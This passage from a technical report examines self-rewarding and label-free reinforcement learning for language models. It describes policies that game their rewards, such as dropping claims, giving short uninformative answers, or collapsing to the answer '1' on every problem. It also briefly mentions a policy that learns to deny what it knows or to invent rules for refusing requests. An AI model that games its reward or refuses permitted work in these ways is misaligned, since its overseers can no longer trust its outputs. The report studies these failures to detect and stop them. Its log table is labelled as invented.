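Under this reward, the policy gains most by dropping the claims it is least likely to get right. An answer with n independent claims, each true with probability p, contains no error with probability pⁿ. With p at 0.9, that is 43% for 8 claims and 8% for 24. Removing a claim that is only 50% likely to be true doubles the chance of earning the reward, while removing one that is 99% likely to be true raises it by only about 1%.

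The results fit this account. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). Across the two long-answer tests, the error rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval slipped only from 54.7% to 53.9%, whereas a reward based on VeriScore lowered it to 42.2%.

However, removing any claim helps a little, so the policy can still gain by saying almost nothing. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the policy produced short, uninformative answers.

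That penalty may partly explain why the results differ from those of the support-only reward that Wang, Yang and colleagues tested. Their reward also penalized unsupported claims, while this one penalized only contradictions, so the model was more likely to keep obscure but true details. Neither experiment separates these causes, and the two measured completeness differently.

### Few of the gains survived a reproduction

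Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for making models more factual and could not reproduce the published results of any of them in full. FLAME and FactAlign train on answers collected before training, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training. FactGRPO is what Amatya and colleagues call the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The binary retrieval-checked reward was not among the five.

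The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with every method and ran the same tests on each version:

| Method | Written TruthfulQA, correct | Written TruthfulQA, declined | Precision in biographies | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 10.8% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 10.8% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 11.1% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 12.4% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
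| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 36.8% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 2.9% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

FAITH had the highest precision because it wrote very little. Its training answers were a few words long, and it still answered briefly when asked for a biography. The only other significant gain over the untrained model was FactGRPO's small increase of 0.017 in F1 on biographies, measured after irrelevant claims were removed.

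The reproduction confirmed that FactGRPO rewards true but irrelevant claims, but found weaker evidence that training made such claims more common. Their average number per answer fell from 1.4 to 1.1 in biographies and rose only from 4.0 to 4.4 on a broader set of factual questions. However, the reproduction used a tenth of the published amount of training and updated only a small set of added weights, so it is a weak test of the original result.

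One of the reproductions in the original setups, that of FactAlign, ran for several rounds. FactAlign collects new answers from the current model and labels each one as desirable or not by its F1@100 score. The original paper reported a gain of 24.8 points. In the reproduction, three rounds with the small model gemma-2b lowered the score by 2.6 points. The researchers had left out the original's general training data, and the original paper also reported a slight loss without it. The published gain therefore seems to have depended on that data, and repeating the factuality rounds could not replace it.

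Changing the evidence source or the grader often moved the scores more than changing the training method did, so a gain of a few points in factual precision is weak evidence unless it appears with more than one grader or source. The 24-point fall in errors under the binary reward is harder to attribute to the choice of test, but it still needs independent reproduction.

### Truth compared with belief

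Most of these results measure the truth of a model's answers, or the closest available proxy for it. TruthfulQA, the closed-book questions and the fables compare answers with a key, and the claim checkers compare them with documents. The tests of flipped verdicts and sycophancy measure consistency and deference to the user. None of these training experiments separately elicited the model's beliefs and compared them with its statements, as *The MASK Benchmark* does.

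Wei and colleagues came somewhat closer by sampling 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, they treated the question as outside the model's knowledge. This estimates what the model can answer, but if the model firmly believes something false, all 256 answers would be wrong.

Chen, Asai and colleagues provide a better check on one kind of statement, "I don't know". After training, their model declined 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and correctly answered 40.2% of those it attempted, or 18.0% of all the questions. When the prompt required an answer to every question, it got 20.6% right. If its other answers stayed the same, the extra 2.6 points came from the questions it had declined, which means it could correctly answer only about one in twenty of them.

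"I don't know" was therefore usually accurate, unlike in Yue and Vance's experiment, where the model knew nearly all the capitals it claimed not to know. A developer can repeat this comparison each round with any short questions that have an answer key. It would reveal a policy that is learning to deny what it knows, but not one that states things it considers false.

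## Deciding when to stop and which round to keep

A developer who repeats the truth check after every round can plot the results beside the judge's scores. Together, the two curves show which of three courses a run is taking:

| Course | Judge's scores | Truth check | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rise | Rises | The judge–truth gap stays level or shrinks |
| Plateau | Rise slowly or level off | Levels off | Preferred and rejected answers become alike |
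| Collapse | Rise, sometimes in a sudden jump | Falls | Answers to unrelated prompts become alike |

A steady gain is hard to confirm because a short run may end before performance starts to decline. J-Zero improved through all ten of its rounds, but whether it would have kept improving is unknown. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero, which rewards the policy's most frequent answer, for 15 rounds on competition mathematics. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4, plateaued through round 8 and began to decline at round 9, so a developer who stopped at round 4 would have reported a steady gain.

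### Repetition when every label is correct

Repeated training might do harm even with a perfect judge. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) tested this by comparing every answer with a known correct one, so a wrong answer couldn't win by sounding convincing. The study trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programs. In each round, each model wrote 50 answers to every problem. It then learned to imitate its correct answers, trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or alternated between the two methods.

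Accuracy rose at first, then leveled off or slipped slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, for example, Mistral-7B rose from 61.8% to a peak of 72.8%. Both right and wrong answers also became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used.

Training seems to have taught the models few new skills and mostly made them more likely to give correct answers they could already find. Wu, Li and Liu gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and a later model had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. This result means little for the commonsense questions, which have five options, because 64 guesses would almost always include the right one.

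Training on GSM8K with DPO raised overall accuracy on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty, but widened the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels. The other two methods lowered overall accuracy.

This experiment serves as a control for the rest of the report's evidence. Repetition alone led to diminishing returns and less variety, but not to a steep fall in accuracy on the training tasks. If accuracy on such tasks drops sharply during a self-rewarding run, the judge's labels are the first thing to suspect.

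### Preferred and rejected answers that become alike

A plateau can also come from the preference pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, starting from the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$
\nabla L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\Big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)
$$

Here m is the quantity in the large brackets of the DPO loss, and the pair's weight, 1 − σ(m), is 0.5 at the start of a round. The last bracket subtracts the change that would make the rejected answer more likely from the change that would make the preferred one more likely. If the two answers are close paraphrases, these changes almost cancel, so the policy learns very little from the pair.

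Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training on Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

| Results from Wang, Wang and colleagues | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 6.3% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
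| Average length (characters) | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.5% | 51.6% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| GSM8K | 53.0% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 54.9% | 55.0% |

The paper describes the vanishing gradient as a collapse of training, but these results look more like a plateau, and the win rate was still rising in round 4. Almost all of the improvement in the TruthfulQA score came in round 1. A developer who cared about truthfulness would have had little reason to run the other three rounds, although the win rate rose by half during them.

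To keep the preferred and rejected answers distinct, the researchers used the original model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scored below the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary model one step ahead and used its best answer as the preferred one if it scored higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this method, which used about as much computing as four ordinary rounds, gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% and raised the TruthfulQA score to 54.4%. Changing only the rejected answers gave a win rate of 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from that change.

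The method probably has the same risk as EvoLM's pairs of new and old answers, because a habit that raises the judge's score without improving the answers would also distinguish new answers from old ones. Answers did grow to 2,063 characters, though a judge that scores both answers in a pair accurately would reduce the risk.

### Training on agreement until every answer is the same

The clearest example of collapse comes from training without a judge model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Training used no answer key. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most frequent one among the 32, and 0 otherwise.

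This worked well at first. The model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems kept out of training roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, the model matched one trained with the answer key.

The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the answer key, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at roughly three-quarters of what training with the answer key eventually achieved, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward and the policy's distance from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model was writing incoherent text followed by the final answer "1", whatever the problem.

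The average reward on a problem is the share of the model's answers that match its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A policy that answers "1" to every problem therefore earns the maximum reward. Early in training, the easiest way to increase agreement was to solve more problems correctly. Shafayat and colleagues think that on hard problems it eventually became easier to increase agreement by no longer solving them.

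The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on the easier MATH problems. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Early stopping.** They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so little was lost.
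- **Labels from a fixed model.** The original model's majority answers served as labels throughout. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, which suggests that updating the labels had added little except risk.
- **Easier problems.** They trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either with the answer key or by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. Accuracy held up for three passes through the data and came close to that of answer-key training on the full set.

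The last remedy may only postpone the collapse. On the easier problems, the reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to gain by exploiting it, but the researchers say longer training could still cause a collapse.

In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), every method that trained without labels eventually collapsed, so the researchers stopped each run at its peak validation accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B got worse from the first step with all of these methods, which made the untrained model the best one to keep. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that correcting a well-chosen set of wrong majority labels greatly reduced the collapse, much as a few known answers did for Rentschler and Roberts. The best way of choosing which labels to correct relied on an oracle that already had the true labels.

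### Rewarding rare answers

Another way to resist collapse is to reward the policy for variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026), Hwang and Hwang calculate how large this bonus must be. An answer's bonus is c × (−log of its share of the group), so rarer answers get a larger bonus.

Consider a group of eight answers close to collapse, with seven the same and one different. The majority reward gives 1 to each of the seven and 0 to the other. The bonus gives c × log(8/7) to the seven and c × log 8 to the other, a difference of c × log 7. The rare answer therefore comes out ahead when

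$$
c > \frac{1}{\log 7} \approx 0.514
$$

This holds if the bonus is added before GRPO rescales the rewards. If it is added afterwards, c must be two to three times as large. A developer who copies a published coefficient but adds the bonus after the rescaling could therefore get no protection.

The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's most frequent answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model's answers had collapsed to a single one on 66% to 79% of the eligible problems, compared with at most 2% with the bonus at c = 0.6.

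The bonus had mixed effects on accuracy. With it, 71.0% of problems had a correct answer among 32 attempts, compared with 56.1% without it. But a single attempt was right 36.5% of the time with the bonus, 48.1% without it, and 35.4% before training. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 attempts, its pick was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% before training.

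The 48.1% is less impressive than it looks because a policy that always gave its original most frequent answer would score 50% on these problems by design. Training without the bonus had moved the policy toward that limit but had not made the majority answers more accurate.

Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of a single problem, that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability. Such a bonus can keep a correct answer available, but correcting a wrong majority requires outside evidence.

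### What the theoretical guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* appears to offer more comfort, since it proves that repeated self-rewarding, with the model's own log-probabilities as the reward, overcomes a poor starting model. The main theorem bounds how often the final model is unsure of itself:

$$
P_x\Big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\Big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}
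$$

Here, y*_T is the model's most probable answer after T rounds. The left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. On the right, n is the number of pairs per round, and κ₀ is large if the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. Because r is less than 1, the κ₀ term shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and in this sense a poor start stops mattering.

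The proof assumes that the set of possible models includes the ideal solution. It also assumes that the model's top answer has a probability of at least c and beats the runner-up by a margin γ on every prompt in every round. For long answers, c is tiny. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and the first term in the brackets is about 190 divided by √n. The bound is then too loose to be useful unless n is very large.

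More importantly, the theorem doesn't involve correct answers. Suppose a model gives 60% to the false claim that eggs need less time at high altitude and 40% to the true one. With this reward, an exact update raises both probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. If the power is 2, the false claim rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This meets the theorem's standard for success, and so would a policy that answers "1" to every problem, at least if we consider only the final answers.

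The theorem therefore guarantees the model's confidence in its own preference. Greater confidence can raise accuracy when the preferred answer is usually right, which would explain the early gains from majority voting. It may also make the model more consistent in stating what it considers most probable. But the model in the example ends up 96% confident in something it had thought 60% likely, with no new evidence, so its stated belief is a less honest account of its doubt.

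### Signals that need no answer key

Known answers are expensive to collect, so developers want a warning sign that doesn't require them. In the 15-round run, Wang, Li and colleagues tracked the variation in rewards, the policy's randomness and two measures of diversity. All four fluctuated without signaling the decline. Wu, Li and Liu had found that diversity fell while accuracy was still rising, so developers can't rely on diversity either to detect a decline or to rule one out.

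Wang, Li and colleagues instead fit a small language model to each round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for that model to predict. They call the difference the learnable information gain and propose stopping when it stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. The gain reached zero at round 3, while accuracy peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9.

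This is promising for runs that fail because the policy keeps training on what it already produces. But it only measures whether the text is new, and a policy that has just learned to invent rules for refusing requests would also produce new text.

Evidence from encoders, a different kind of model that turns data into numerical representations, is discouraging. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) found that, in runs where encoder quality was known to decline, the best alarms caught only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes through the data). For most of the unlabeled signals, using the signal to choose a checkpoint worked about as well as taking the last one.

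A change in behavior can still justify an alarm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes agents whose number of turns per task shifted about fifteen steps before their reward collapsed. It recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as the count passes about 1.5 times its usual level. In a self-rewarding loop, the reward may never fall, so developers can't rely on a drop in reward as a warning.

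### A validation score that shares the judge's errors

Choosing a round by validation score is safer than keeping the last one, as long as the score does not come from the training judge. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct a text from another model's internal state. They ran up to six rounds of DPO and kept the round with the best validation performance, usually the fourth or fifth. The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied most of the training reward and graded the results.

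One version's overall score rose from 0.458 to 0.608 over four rounds, but the share of its outputs in which at least half the four-word phrases were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. On medical summaries that were unlike the training texts and could be checked with fixed rules, the share with the patient's sex correct fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model with no information about the patient.

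*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains two problems with choosing a round by its score. An outside grader that shares part of the judge's bias will also count part of the false gain as real. And picking the round with the best of several noisy scores makes that round look better than it is, even when no round improved anything. With six equally good models and independent errors, the best score will on average be 1.27 standard errors too high, or about 2.7 points on 500 questions with accuracy near 65%. The real figure is probably lower, because asking every model the same questions makes their errors more alike.

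The final test therefore needs questions that weren't used to choose the round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked at 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% had such a test, and only 11% reported both the loop's own scores and outside scores for the same rounds.

### A stopping procedure

These are the figures to record for the model before training and after each round:

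| Record | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | Share of truth-check answers the judge accepts | It rises and accuracy does not |
| Truth check | Correct, wrong and declined answers, and the false-positive rate | Accuracy falls, or the model declines questions it used to answer |
| Claim error rate | Unsupported claims as a share of all claims in long answers | It rises, even if the number of true claims also rises |
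| Length | Average length, and the share of answers that hit the limit | It grows without a gain in accuracy |
| Score spread | A frozen judge's score for preferred answers minus rejected ones | It shrinks toward zero |
| Diversity | Different final answers in eight attempts at a question | Unrelated questions start getting the same answer |

The developer then follows five steps:

1. Save every round. The untrained model is the first one to keep.
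2. Compare each new round with the kept model on the same questions. Count the questions gained, g, and lost, l. If gains and losses were equally likely, their difference would have a standard deviation of √(g + l), so treat a difference of more than twice that as clear.
3. Replace the kept model only if the gain is clear and the claim error rate has not risen.
4. Stop after a clear loss, or after two rounds in a row without a clear gain, whatever the judge's scores do.
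5. Test the kept model once on new questions.

The second condition in step 4 matters because accuracy may never fall. In Zhou's loop, accuracy stayed flat while the judge's acceptance rose above 90%, so a rule based only on a loss of accuracy would have let the run continue. If acceptance rises during a clear loss of accuracy, the developer should change the judge or its labels before resuming from the kept round.

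Not all of these rules have the same support:

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Keep the best checked round instead of the last | Experiments in mathematics, including those of Shafayat and colleagues |
| Use a small set of known answers to find the peak | Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with about 174 problems |
| Don't rely on unlabeled signals alone | One 15-round run and the experiments on encoders |
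| Stop when the judge's score and the truth check diverge | Inferred from runs where they diverged |
| Treat a shrinking score spread as a sign of a plateau | Inferred, since Wang, Wang and colleagues measured it but did not use it to stop |
| Allow two rounds without a clear gain | Borrowed from the rule for information gain, and untested for accuracy |
| Keep the earlier of two tied rounds | Inferred from the growth of length and repetition in later rounds |

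Here is an invented log from a run with 500 truth-check questions:

| Invented log | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 70% | 75% | 80% | 84% | 89% | 94% |
| Correct | 58% | 62% | 65% | 66% | 61% | 55% |
| Judge–truth gap (points) | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 28 | 39 |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 42% | 50% | 59% | 75% | 88% |
| Claim error rate | 14% | 13% | 12% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
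| Average length (words) | 210 | 230 | 250 | 310 | 420 | 560 |
| Score spread (out of 10) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Different answers in eight attempts | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Round 1 gains 46 questions and loses 26. The difference of 20 is more than 2√72, or about 17, so round 1 replaces the untrained model. Round 2 gains 33 and loses 18. The difference of 15 is more than 2√51, or about 14.3, so round 2 replaces round 1.

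Round 3 has the highest accuracy in the log, but it is only five questions ahead of round 2: it got 24 right that round 2 got wrong, and 19 wrong that round 2 got right. That difference could easily be noise, and the claim error rate has risen from 12% to 15%, so the developer keeps round 2 and allows one more round.

Round 4 correctly answers 21 questions that round 2 got wrong, but gets 41 wrong that round 2 answered correctly. This is a clear loss, so the run stops there. The table includes round 5 only to show what would have followed. Round 5 has the highest judge scores of any round, but it is less accurate than the model before training.

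The developer now tests the round 2 model and the untrained model on 500 new questions. If they get 64% and 58% right, respectively, the developer would report a gain of 6 points on questions like these. A second run from the same starting model would show whether the gain came from the training recipe or from luck.
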